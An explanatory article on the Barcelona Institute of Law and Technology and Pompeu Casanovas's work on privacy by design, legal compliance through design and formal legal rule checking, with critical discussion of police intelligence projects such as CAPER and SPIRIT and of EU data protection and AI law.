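# Privacy by design, legal compliance and the "meta-rule of law" in the work of the Institute of Law and Technology in Barcelona (IDT-UAB)

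## The institute and the legal problem it works on

The Institute of Law and Technology (IDT-UAB, after its Catalan name) is a research centre in the law faculty of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). Its researchers study how to build legal protections, especially for personal data, into software and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas founded the institute and, with colleagues in Spain, Italy and Australia, has developed a theory of how law can work inside such systems. The theory starts with privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a system from the outset, and leads to the meta-rule of law, a proposal to extend the safeguards of the rule of law to computer systems and the institutions around them.

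### History, people and money

UAB founded the institute in 2005 within its Department of Political Science and Public Law, according to UAB's *Institute of Law and Technology (IDT)*. It grew out of a group that had applied social science methods to law since 1992, and it kept some of the group's interests, such as the study of judges, alongside its work on AI. By then, Casanovas had been teaching courses on AI and law for several years. The institute started from the view, expressed in a 2005 position paper in the UAB repository, that technology "is changing the nature of contemporary law" and the way law relates to other forms of governance.

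Esther Zapater, a specialist in public international law and former dean of the law faculty, now directs the institute. The executive director, Jorge González-Conejero, is a computer scientist. IDT-UAB's *People* (2022), a staff list that the institute last changed in November 2025, lists Casanovas as founder and former head. Most of the eighteen people listed teach law at the university, in fields as varied as tax, shipping and civil procedure.

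Competitive grants, most of them European, pay for the project work. IDT-UAB's *International Projects & Contracts* (2022) lists twelve projects and contracts that started between 2011 and 2024. The EU's research programmes funded ten of them and its justice programme one; the twelfth was a contract with Deakin University in Australia. Half of the twelve came from EU calls for security research, so the institute's lawyers have spent much of their time on tools for police work, video surveillance and migration management. Spain's Ministry of Science and Innovation has also funded work, including a project on legal aspects of the data economy that ended in 2025.

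In an undated profile on UAB's research portal, the institute reports a larger total of ten European, four national and six Australian projects won in competition "in the last five years". The figure probably describes the late 2010s, because the profile still lists Casanovas as director and the Australian research programme he took part in ran from 2017 to 2020. The total must also include work missing from the list of twelve, which has only one Australian contract.

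In a typical European project, companies and universities build a tool together, and IDT-UAB joins them as the legal and ethical partner. It says that it identifies the laws and ethical standards that apply and turns them into requirements for all research in the project. It also describes assessing the technology's legal, ethical and social risks, proposing technical or organisational measures against them, and advising the other partners when questions come up. Its role includes setting up monitoring, with outside experts on an independent ethics board. The outside experts matter because the institute belongs to the consortium it monitors and shares its interest in delivering a product. In April 2026, for example, IDT-UAB reported on its monitoring to the partners of INDUX-R, a project on extended reality for industry.

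### Casanovas and his co-authors

This project work overlaps with Casanovas's theory less than one might expect, given that both come from the same institute. González-Conejero leads INDUX-R, and the nine-person team that UAB lists for it does not include Casanovas. Other members of the institute publish mostly ordinary legal scholarship, such as 2025 articles on foreign-currency mortgages and the territorial reach of the EU's AI law. However, Casanovas took part in several of the European projects, and IDT-UAB names him as a key researcher in four, so there has been some connection between his theory and the project work.

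Casanovas is a professor of law at UAB and is also affiliated with La Trobe University in Melbourne and IIIA-CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council's AI research institute on the UAB campus. The Australian connection shaped the theory a good deal. Casanovas was a key researcher in the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre, a government-funded programme on data analysis for national security, and several of his regular co-authors have also worked in Australia. Louis de Koker is a law professor at La Trobe. Mustafa Hashmi and Ho-Pun Lam are computer scientists who worked at Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Marta Poblet helped to run the institute in Barcelona before moving to RMIT University in Melbourne.

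Two more recurring names are Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel, a specialist in linked data at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, and Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin. People from this circle, in varying combinations, wrote the proposals on legal compliance and the meta-rule of law. The institute's account of its work in European projects mentions neither the meta-rule of law nor any formal language for legal rules.

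### Rules that run in software

A police force might use a program to search several databases and link records that seem to concern the same person. Each link applies rules about which databases the program may open, how closely two names must match, and how long the result stays on file. The program may make thousands of links in an afternoon. A data protection authority might inspect it once in several years, and a court will examine it only if someone learns of a wrong link and sues. Nearly every application of the rules therefore goes unreviewed, and the program's designers have decided in advance much of what the law leaves to officials and judges.

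Human officials also make mistakes that nobody reviews, but an official who sees that a rule leads to an absurd result can stop and ask. A program with a faulty matching rule will repeat the fault in every case that fits. The same consistency makes it attractive to build law into programs, because a built-in safeguard operates every time. For example, a search tool with no access to medical files cannot open one, even if its user is curious or in a hurry.

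Lawyers treat this as a problem for the rule of law, which ordinarily means that law binds rulers and ruled alike. Officials may use only the powers that general and public rules give them, people can find out beforehand what the rules require, and independent courts can check what officials have done. A harsh law could satisfy all these formal demands, so the substantive version of the principle adds fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Software makes both versions harder to uphold, because outsiders cannot read a rule in unpublished code, and a court can hardly check a decision if the program kept no record of how it was made.

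### What the GDPR and the AI Act require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, protects people when others process their personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A name is personal data, and so is a customer number or a record of phone locations if someone can link it to a person. Processing requires a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and a specified purpose. The data must not go beyond what that purpose requires or be kept longer than necessary for it. People can ask to see and correct the data about them, and in some cases to have it erased.

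Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company that handles the data only on the controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. In the example above, the police force is the controller, even if an outside firm wrote the program and runs the servers. The firm that made the design choices may therefore have few of the duties that depend on them. Police investigations come under a related law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, which uses the same notion of controller.

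A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The controller describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to those people and sets out measures to reduce them. If the risk stays high despite the measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. The institute's risk assessments in European projects follow much the same order.

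Parts of the GDPR may soon change. The European Commission has proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which includes a new definition of personal data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of identifying details with codes, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The privacy campaign group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments from the European Parliament's side for its *Ranking*. The changes were still only planned in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, described a European Trade Union Institute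 study which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The dispute matters for anyone who builds the GDPR into software, because the definition of personal data determines whether the regulation applies to a given piece of data. If the definition changes, someone has to find and revise every component that relies on the old one.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead treats an AI system rather like a product whose maker must show that it is safe, so many of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The duties increase with the risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, good-quality training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment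 and law enforcement, as well as AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Chatbots and synthetic images have lighter transparency duties, and most other systems face few new obligations. Providers of general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many uses, have separate duties.

In July 2026 the EU legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The main dates, following the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are now these:

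| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy of staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for the rules then applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone uses, such as employment and law enforcement |
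| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started in August 2026 for stand-alone uses and in August 2027 for products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The part of the Act that most directly affects police and migration tools therefore does not yet apply.

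The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies found it hard to prepare for their legal duties while nobody had worked out what those duties required in technical terms, a problem central to the institute's subject. For example, an engineer cannot tell from a duty to ensure "human oversight" which screen, alarm or stop button to build.

### The Web of Data and ontologies

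A program can comply with a legal rule only if it has the relevant facts in a form it can process. Much of the theory assumes that these facts will come from the Web of Data, which is data that publishers put online in linked, machine-readable form so that programs can combine and reason over it. Each thing described there, such as a clinic, a patient record or an article of a statute, has its own identifier, usually a web address. Publishers describe it in short statements that connect two things by a relation. When two publishers use the same identifier, a program can join their statements.

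For that to work, the publishers need a common vocabulary. Computer scientists call this an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them.

- A clinic's database: record 17 is an allergy record.
- A medical ontology: every allergy record is health data.
- A dataset of EU legislation: Article 9 of the GDPR governs health data.

A program can derive in two steps that Article 9 governs record 17, even though no source contains that fact. It can then warn a clerk who is about to send the record to an advertiser. If legislators later move the rule to another article, only the third source needs correcting. Lynx, a European project with IDT-UAB among its partners, aimed to link laws, court decisions and standards from several countries and languages in this way, so that small companies trading abroad could find the rules that apply to them.

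The derivation is reliable only if its second statement is correct. An allergy record is easy to classify as health data, but a supermarket's record of someone who buys gluten-free bread every week is harder, since it may reveal an illness or just a preference. Someone has to decide how to classify such records before the ontology can include the answer, and the program will then apply that decision to every customer.

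## Privacy by design and data protection in the institute's projects

Designers make choices like the one about the supermarket's records while they are still deciding what a system will hold and who may search it, and privacy by design starts at the same stage.

### The seven principles and the legal duty

Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, developed the idea in the 1990s, and an international conference of data protection commissioners endorsed it in 2010. According to AEPD's *A Guide to Privacy by Design* (2019), a manual from Spain's data protection agency, her seven founding principles mean roughly this:

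1. Prevent harm to privacy instead of repairing it afterwards.
2. Make the most private setting the default, so that people who change nothing get full protection.
3. Treat privacy as part of the system, from the first plans onwards.
4. Look for solutions that serve privacy and the system's other purposes together.
5. Protect data from collection to destruction.
6. Let outsiders check how the organisation handles data.
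7. Keep the user's interests at the centre.

Article 25 of the GDPR made part of privacy by design a legal requirement, under the name "data protection by design and by default". The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) treats the two terms as equivalent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, whom the agency quotes, uses "privacy by design" for the broad idea and "data protection by design and by default" for the legal obligations. That usage is clearer because it separates Cavoukian's principles, which are not legally binding in themselves, from the obligations in Article 25, which can be enforced with fines.

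Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons from the Enforcement of Article 25 GDPR* (2023) divides Article 25 into two duties for the controller. The first is to take technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, that put the data protection principles into effect. This duty applies during both planning and processing, and what counts as enough depends on the risk, the cost and the state of technology. The second is to make sure that, by default, the system processes only the data necessary for each purpose. For example, a new social media profile may not be open to everyone until its owner chooses that. Directive (EU) 2016/680 has a very similar provision for police investigations.

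### The objection to hardcoding

While the GDPR was still a draft, the Dutch legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes asked how literally controllers should take the new duty of privacy by design. They rejected the strictest reading, under which engineers would write the legal rules into the software so that it could not break them, an approach lawyers call hardcoding or techno-regulation.

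They first argue that the text does not tell controllers how to fulfil the duty, so hardcoding is one interpretation among several. As Porcedda (2019) summarises in *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law*, they then argue that legal rules require flexible application. Whether the police need a witness's address, for instance, depends on the investigation, and no programmer can list every case beforehand. They add that a duty to use one kind of technical solution fits badly with data protection law, which is technology-neutral and applies the same rules to filing cabinets, databases and future technologies. They conclude that privacy by design cannot be a shortcut to automated compliance, and that regulators would achieve more by fostering the right mindset in the people who build and run systems.

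The argument against hardcoding data protection law is strong for the law as a whole but weaker for parts of it. For example, a rule that the system must record every search needs little interpretation. Engineers can also keep the rules in a separate file that the program consults, so that a change in the law does not require a new program, although someone still has to interpret the law before writing the file. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021) later called the search for more adaptable code "softcoding" in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*.

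Casanovas accepted most of this. In *Open Source Intelligence, Open Social Intelligence and Privacy by Design* (Casanovas 2014), he agreed that law "cannot be completely modelled", because people interpret the same article differently each time they apply it, but he insisted that it can be modelled in part. He drew a different conclusion from these limits, proposing to design institutions to handle what cannot be coded. This meant dividing tasks among users, writing protocols and giving supervisors access to the records. He called this an indirect strategy. It involves more than a mindset, since some of the institutional rules are binding, but does not require full automation.

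### Ethics as regulation

The article *Semantic Web Regulatory Models* (Casanovas, 2014; in print 2015) sets out the theory behind this strategy. The Semantic Web is the set of techniques behind the Web of Data, and a regulatory model is the mix of principles, norms and technical rules that governs a platform. Casanovas distinguished normative models from institutional ones. Normative models mainly encode rights and duties, as Creative Commons does with its machine-readable copyright licences. Institutional models organise the relations between a platform, its users and their organisations.

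Casanovas compared the principles of privacy by design with those of three other movements: linked open data, which covers how to publish on the Web of Data; legal information institutes, which put statutes and judgments online for free; and online dispute resolution, which settles conflicts over the internet, often between buyers and sellers. He found a "striking coincidence" in the aims, structure and number of the principles, but privacy by design centres on the user, linked open data on data and protocols, legal information institutes on the platform, and online dispute resolution on the procedure. The same rights therefore recur with different weights. Privacy designers, for example, give the most weight to consent, while legal information institutes give the most weight to the freedom to republish.

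Some of this coincidence comes from how he arranged the comparison. He used Cavoukian's seven principles as the rows of a table and sorted the other sets into them, although the first list of linked data principles, which he also quotes, had only four. Some of the matches are loose, such as the row that groups prevention of privacy harm with web identifiers and the willingness to negotiate.

From this comparison, he argued that ethics should have a regulatory role. He noted that ethics already has legal effects, since parties can invoke ethical codes in court and EU security policies require impact assessments. His more ambitious argument was that only shared ethical principles can coordinate the web, because it crosses all jurisdictions while law always belongs to one. As he put it, "if it is legal, it cannot be global". He also held that the legal validity of a regulatory system depends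 on how enforceable its hard law is, how effective its soft law is, how efficient its policies are and how just its ethics is.

The jurisdiction argument shows that the law has a gap, but not that ethics can fill it. People in different countries also disagree about ethics, and a company that ignores a shared principle may face no sanction. Casanovas conceded that it was far from clear how to measure the ethical component.

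### CAPER

He worked out the institutional kind of model in CAPER, a project that ran from July 2011 to October 2014. Its 17 partners built a platform to help police find traces of organised crime in open, or publicly accessible, sources. According to the consortium's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, the software collected text, images, sound and video from websites, social networks and broadcasts. It analysed text in 14 languages, recognised faces and voices, and mapped relations between Facebook users. Police could combine the results with their own files.

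A scenario in *Fighting Organized Crime Through Open Source Intelligence*, by Casanovas, Arraiza and colleagues, shows how widely police can search personal information with open source intelligence tools. An analyst suspects that a group is selling expired medicines. The analyst looks up which employees of 31 pharmacies and 20 laboratories own cars or houses and how they are connected, then starts a new search on each suspect. Most of the employees may have done nothing wrong. Casanovas and his co-authors rejected the view, common among users of such tools, that public information can be used freely. They also doubted Cavoukian's claim that privacy and security are not opposed, writing that it was "not evident in the fight against organized crime" because police want these tools in order to find as much personal information as possible.

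IDT-UAB shared responsibility for the legal and ethical work with another partner, BAK. The team assessed the effects on privacy, set up an independent ethics committee and consulted data protection authorities. On the authorities' advice, it made sure investigators could trace platform activity through logs. The platform separated roles, so a system administrator could not act as an analyst at the same time. A human analyst decided whether to treat someone as a suspect.

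Casanovas and his co-authors borrowed the concept of revocable privacy for the overall design. Under this concept, a system reveals personal data only when a condition set in advance has been met. Either trusted people check the condition or the architecture enforces it, and CAPER was meant to combine the two. The concept came from work by Koops, Leenes and the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman on VIRTUOSO, a similar project. The critics of hardcoding were also looking for technical safeguards, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

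CAPER also provided a small test of their objection. Casanovas tried to map 23 data protection rules onto the platform's workflow but could not place nine of them, because they concerned the behaviour of the police. One of the nine required every force to carry out its own privacy impact assessment. Another forbade anyone to infer an automated classification of suspects, victims or witnesses from the results. The remaining 14 rules corresponded to steps in the processing, but this does not prove that code can enforce them.

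Several people checked parts of the system:

- A security audit found faults in the servers, which the consortium repaired before the platform passed.
- Data protection specialists from Europol, Eurojust and the Spanish agency discussed the project at two meetings.
- The final ethical audit was positive, but it was a product of the same work package that had designed the safeguards.
- Police testers found that the platform saved time. They also met false positives and instability, and the consortium concluded that CAPER was not ready for the market.

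The police tests mainly assessed usefulness. A false positive wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it could lead to an investigation of the person whose face or name the program matched by mistake.

The partners also disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about whether the system was neutral. In the final report, the consortium called the collection and analysis "neutral" and free of cultural bias because no human took part in them. Casanovas and his co-authors had written that "there are no neutral ontologies", and CAPER's own design supports them. Its crime ontology had to reflect that, in their example, possession of drugs was a crime in the United Kingdom but not in Spain. People chose those categories and the slang terms that the crawler looked for.

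### SPIRIT

In SPIRIT, which reported on its work up to October 2021, the police wanted help with the narrower task of identifying people. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists tasks such as inferring an identity from a name or a physical attribute. According to Hellenic Police's *SPIRIT*, the tools would use open and closed sources, social networks and the dark web to draw graphs of the relations between people and other entities.

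This purpose makes privacy by design unusually difficult. Porcedda merged two lists of privacy engineering goals, and the first goal in the merged list is unlinkability, which means hiding the connections between actions, identities and pieces of information. SPIRIT existed to make such connections. Its designers could limit who saw a connection and when, but they could not hide the connections for people the police were looking for without defeating the tool's purpose.

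According to UAB's *Scalable privacy preserving intelligence analysis for resolving identities (SPIRIT)*, their answer was to build anonymisation and privacy filters into the workflow while keeping as much information as the police could legally use. CORDIS reports that the requirements also included an audit trail. The institute's researchers also worked on problems around the software. Casanovas, Morris and colleagues (2019) studied incidental findings, which are things the police discover without looking for them, using a risk analysis and a questionnaire for officers. *Legal and Ethical Framework and Risk analysis* (Varela, Teodoro and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the data for tests and demonstrations. Such data needs its own rules because a trial on real people's accounts already processes their personal data.

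By 2021 the safeguards had become a named part of the platform, the "Legal, Ethics and Privacy Subsystem" in SPIRIT (2021), which brought them closer to code than CAPER's recommendations. External oversight was more limited. SPIRIT (2023) lists notifications to national data protection authorities and opinions from the Catalan Artificial Intelligence Association and an ethics committee of UAB, the institute's own university.

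The police were to test whether the tools met their requirements, and CORDIS's *Scalable privacy preserving intelligence analysis for resolving identities* describes a report meant to contain every end-user evaluation. *SPIRIT*, by the German research partner Fraunhofer IDMT, describes the result as a prototype. Officers can judge well whether a search helps them, but they are less able to notice a link that is plausible but wrong.

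### ITFLOWS and INDUX-R

In *A Three Steps Methodological Approach to Legal Governance Validation*, Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) list ITFLOWS, CAPER, SPIRIT and a manufacturing project, OPTIMAI, among the projects in which some of them partially applied their approach. ITFLOWS developed tools and methods for managing migration flows. In this field, protecting personal data addresses only part of the risk. A forecast of how many people will arrive at a border need not identify any of them, but anonymisation does not stop a government from using it to keep them out instead of preparing beds.

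INDUX-R, the current project, has less to do with state coercion. Its partners develop extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, for uses such as medical training, cultural tourism and sports-car broadcasts. Headsets have to track their wearers' movements, so even entertainment can produce detailed data about a person's body. At the project's first plenary meeting in May 2024, the Institute of Law and Technology set out a strategy for monitoring and enforcing the legal and ethical requirements.

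### Acceptable tools or borrowed legitimacy

The best argument for safeguards in police tools is that, if the police will search the web anyway, a tool with safeguards could protect people better than no tool. Before CAPER, the participating forces searched open sources mostly by hand. An officer with a browser can look up a neighbour and leave little trace, but a platform with separate roles and complete logs makes this abuse easier to detect.

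But the tool also changes how much searching is done. CAPER could download and analyse thousands of documents in minutes or hours, and one partner estimated that it could save 30% of the staff time spent on digital surveillance. A police force might use that time to watch more people. Access controls and logs do little to prevent this, because each additional search may be properly authorised.

There is also some evidence for the worry about legitimacy. In its final report, the CAPER consortium wrote that its legal and ethical procedures meant the platform could "foster the general trust in the activities of governments". The platform was still a prototype that produced false positives, and the ethical audit supporting the claim came from inside the project. Several of the safeguards were also duties of the police forces, so they would protect people only if the forces kept to them after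 the project's lawyers had left.

Casanovas and his co-authors accept that safeguards cannot justify every tool. They follow a 2014 opinion of the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, that core principles such as human dignity must not be traded for security. EU law sets a similar limit. As Porcedda explains, the state may restrict the rights to private life and data protection but may not violate their essence. Whether a tool respects that limit depends first on its purpose and scale, which a consortium has largely fixed by the time its legal partner starts work. The legal partner can still change the design. CAPER's engineers, for example, had to revise the database behind their image comparison because of data protection problems. Stronger evidence of the legal partner's influence would be a case where its advice led a consortium to give up a capability the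 police wanted.

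## Turning law into rules a machine can check, and where that stops

For CAPER, Casanovas compared the data protection rules with the platform's workflow himself. Before a program can make that comparison, someone has to rewrite the rules in a formal language. This works well for some parts of the law. Casanovas and his Australian co-authors developed their theory of compliance largely around the parts where it does not.

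### Compliance by detection, by design and through design

*Legal Compliance by Design (LCbD) and through Design (LCtD)*, a 2017 survey by Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker, distinguished several approaches to compliance. Compliance by detection means checking a process while it runs or afterwards. A company that reviews its files and finds that it reported a data breach too late should then redesign its procedure. Compliance by design means taking the rules into account when first designing the process, to prevent violations. The same company might build a countdown to the reporting deadline into its incident form. Organisations usually need both approaches, since staff can ignore even a well-designed form.

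Legal compliance by design (LCbD) applies this idea to legal requirements that experts have turned into formal rules. Interest in it grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that gave public companies and accounting firms many new duties. Legal compliance through design (LCtD) is the survey's own term for a wider process that also includes legal interpretation, institutions, ethics and human decisions. *Legal Compliance Through Design*, a 2018 follow-up by Hashmi, Casanovas and de Koker, called the two an overlapping continuum. This makes it hard to tell when a project has moved from one to the other.

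### Writing rules in LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML is a standard format for writing legal rules so that programs can process them. It was developed by a committee of OASIS, an industry standards body, and not by the institute, although one of its designers, the computer scientist Guido Governatori, later worked with Casanovas in Australia. A LegalRuleML file records whether a rule creates an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, who must follow it, in which jurisdiction and from what date. It also links the rule to its source in the legal text and records who wrote the formal version, which is useful when two lawyers read the same article differently.

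The rules are usually defeasible, which means a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. When two rules conflict, a separate statement in the file determines which prevails.

In *Semantic Business Process Regulatory Compliance Checking Using LegalRuleML*, Governatori, Hashmi and colleagues (2016) tried LegalRuleML on an Australian consumer code for telecommunications. They modelled the 2012 and 2016 versions together. Most sections had not changed, so the two versions could share the rules for those sections, and only the amended sections needed new rules.

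In one of their rules, the translation also changes the meaning. The code forbids a provider to cancel a customer's service "only because" the customer took an unresolved complaint to an outside body. The formal rule forbids cancellation whenever there is a complaint, the provider has not resolved it, and the customer has gone to the outside body. It omits "only because", so it also protects a customer who has stopped paying, unless someone adds an exception.

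### How Regorous checks a process

LegalRuleML stores rules but does not apply them. Governatori (2014) presented Regorous, a program that does, in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*. He built it at NICTA, an Australian research centre that later became part of CSIRO's Data61.

Regorous needs a flow chart of a business process and a set of formal rules. An analyst first adds notes to each task in the flow chart to describe its effects, such as "customer informed". The check then has seven steps:

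1. Regorous lists every possible route through the flow chart, called a trace. It follows each loop once.
2. It goes through a trace task by task and keeps a running record of the effects.
3. At each task, a reasoning engine works out which obligations these effects trigger.
4. Regorous adds them to the obligations still open from earlier tasks.
5. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending.
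6. If it finds a violation, it checks whether a later act has compensated for it.
7. It repeats the procedure for all other traces.

A trace passes if it fulfils every obligation or compensates for any it violates. The process is fully compliant if all traces pass, and weakly compliant if at least one does. Weak compliance is a very low standard, because a process with one trace that passes and ninety-nine that fail would meet it.

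Governatori, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, writes a rule as *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ⇒ *c*, where the *a*'s are conditions and *c* is the legal effect. In his "reparation chain", *c*₁ ⊗ *c*₂, the company must do *c*₁, and if it fails to, it must do *c*₂ to compensate.

The number of traces can grow very quickly with the size of the process, and no known method is fast in every case. Governatori reports that this did not seem to matter in pilot projects with companies in banking, insurance, telecommunications and construction. Regorous can also check a process while it runs or replay old records, so the same rules can be used both to design compliant processes and to detect breaches.

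### An example: reporting a data breach

The following example is a simplified illustration and does not come from the work of Casanovas or Governatori. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty does not apply if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A controller that notifies later must give reasons for the delay. An analyst might write this as two rules and a priority:

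- R1: breach, controller aware ⇒ notify within 72 hours ⊗ notify late with reasons
- R2: breach, risk unlikely ⇒ no duty to notify
- R2 overrides R1.

Suppose that a company's procedure allows three runs:

| Run | What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A | A customer list leaks. The company notifies the authority after 50 hours. | R1 applies and the company fulfils it. Compliant. |
| B | An employee loses an encrypted laptop. The privacy officer enters "risk unlikely", and the company does not notify. | R2 defeats R1. Compliant. |
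| C | A customer list leaks. The company notifies after 90 hours and explains the delay. | The company violates the first part of R1 and fulfils the second. Compliant. |

All three runs pass, so the procedure is fully compliant. If the form also let staff send a late notice without giving reasons, that run would fail and the procedure would be only weakly compliant.

The result for run B depends on the officer's entry. If the officer had entered "risk likely", the same silence would have been a violation. The program has no information about whether the laptop's password was on a note in the same bag, or whether the files could endanger someone if a violent former partner found them. The telecommunications code avoids a similar difficulty in its definition of a complaint. A provider that is unsure whether a call is a complaint must ask the customer and rely on the answer. A company with a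 lost laptop has nobody who could settle the matter so simply.

Run C passes because the analyst chose to treat late notice as a repair. Article 33 requires reasons for a delay, but it does not say that those reasons excuse the delay. Another analyst could use what Governatori calls a perdurant obligation, which stays in force after its deadline. The company would still have to notify, but doing so would not remove the violation, so run C would fail. Under a third reading, based on the words "where feasible", the company may not have violated anything if it could not have notified sooner. Regorous can apply any of these readings consistently, but a lawyer has to choose one beforehand, and an authority or court may later reject it.

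The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit the duty to breaches likely to result in a high risk. An engineer could easily update the deadline, but applying the new risk threshold would require as much judgement as applying the old one.

### What the surveys counted

To find out how far the literature on compliance dealt with such problems, Casanovas and his co-authors had reviewed 280 publications by 2017. Most of the technical work concerned business processes. They also cited a meta-analysis of earlier reviews, in which only 16% of the studies covered compliance analysis and 4% covered enactment (putting compliance into practice). Researchers had paid much more attention to requirements and methods than to what organisations did with them.

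For the follow-up, Hashmi and colleagues collected 324 articles and kept 289. They coded the texts with 126 labels under four headings (hard law, soft law, policies and ethics) and calculated how strongly the labelled concepts were related. Under hard law, 52% of 106 concepts had a similarity score of zero, and the team concluded that the literature had not discussed them. However, the score measures the overlap between two concepts, so a zero may only mean that no article discusses them together. The team had also searched mainly general and technical databases, which probably contain little constitutional law.

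The next round partly corrected this. Casanovas and Hashmi (2019), in *Compliance by Design (CbD) and Compliance through Design (CtD)*, list four legal databases among their sources. The final survey covered nearly 900 articles. Casanovas and colleagues report coding with 327 labels for concepts and 157 for relations between them. De Koker, Casanovas and Hashmi (2021), in *The rule of law and compliance*, found the resulting groups of concepts useful for distinguishing compliance by design from compliance through design. But the headings came from the team's own theory. The surveys are fairly good evidence that technical authors neglect much of the law, but they provide no evidence that LCtD would produce better systems.

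### Why a bank's choices matter

The argument for LCtD rests more on an example from banking. Laws generally require banks to collect each customer's name and other details and, depending on the risk, to check them against official documents or reliable data. In the example, one bank decides that the spirit of the law now requires a phone number, because the statute is 20 years old and predates mobile phones. Another bank reads the text literally and saves the cost of collecting and storing the numbers. Other banks would like more data but have computer systems too old to handle it, and some want the data for marketing.

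Each bank could build its own interpretation into a checker and pass. Casanovas and colleagues conclude that automated compliance means compliance with a model people have extracted from several sources, and that this extraction "is not neutral". The extraction can also affect public policy, because strict identification rules may keep people from marginalised communities out of the banking system. Under LCtD, designers should therefore make such choices, and the reasons for them, explicit.

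This is a sound criticism of any tool that claims to check compliance with "the law". But the example also shows how a company could misuse LCtD. A bank that wants phone numbers for marketing could present the requirement to give one as its chosen way of complying with the law. Once customers cannot get past the form without giving a number, they cannot tell whether the law requires it or only the bank does. Collecting this extra data might be unlawful under the GDPR. Recording the bank's reasons would help customers only if someone outside the bank could read and challenge them.

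### Spent convictions in Australia

Between 2018 and 2019, the team tried its approach on Australia's rules for spent convictions. These are old convictions, usually for less serious crimes, that the authorities hide from public view after a waiting period. Under the general definition, a conviction is spent once ten years have passed since the conviction, or five for juvenile offenders, provided the person has not reoffended and any prison sentence was no longer than 30 months. Exclusions allow disclosure for certain purposes, often sensitive jobs such as police work or childcare, and the rules differ between states and territories. In 2016–17 the national checking service processed 4.75 million checks and sent 1.42 million of them, about 30%, to police agencies, which had to assess what they could disclose.

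In *Legal and Technical Report on Spent Convictions* (2019), Casanovas, de Koker and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a proof of concept for the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. Lawyers, mostly at La Trobe University, analysed the legislation and case law. Governatori modelled the scheme in defeasible logic, and Rodríguez-Doncel, with help from the institute's González-Conejero, worked on publishing the law as data.

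In the sample case, the Australian Federal Police are considering Person A as a management consultant. Person A has two convictions for insider trading from 1998 and was released on a good behaviour bond. A program can easily work out that ten years have passed and that a bond is not a prison sentence. Deciding whether an exclusion meant for police work covers a management consultant is harder.

The project produced a partial model of the scheme. Casanovas and colleagues concluded that existing business compliance tools could not yet handle such problems, and that acceptable results required combining institutional, legal and computational methods. They recommended examining questions of procedure, interpretation and constitutional law alongside the modelling. This supports their diagnosis that formal rules are not enough. The practical question is how many of the 1.42 million referrals a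 program could settle correctly, which a few sample cases cannot show.

### Newer checkers and language models

Researchers have applied similar tools to the GDPR. One proof of concept combined LegalRuleML and Regorous with an ontology of data protection concepts to detect or prevent breaches of privacy rules. In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) built a checker for Directive (EU) 2016/680, the data protection law for police investigations.

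For each article, their program uses one rule to test whether the article applies and a second to test whether the situation meets its conditions. If the situation meets none of these conditions, the program finds the rules that came closest to being met and asks the user for the missing facts. If two rules contradict each other, it asks the user which should prevail and sends the answer to an expert for approval.

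The program still cannot check whether its inputs are correct. Article 10 of the directive allows the police to process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only where "strictly necessary". The program represents necessity as either true or false. An officer who wants the data can enter "true", and so decides whether the condition meant to restrain the police is met.

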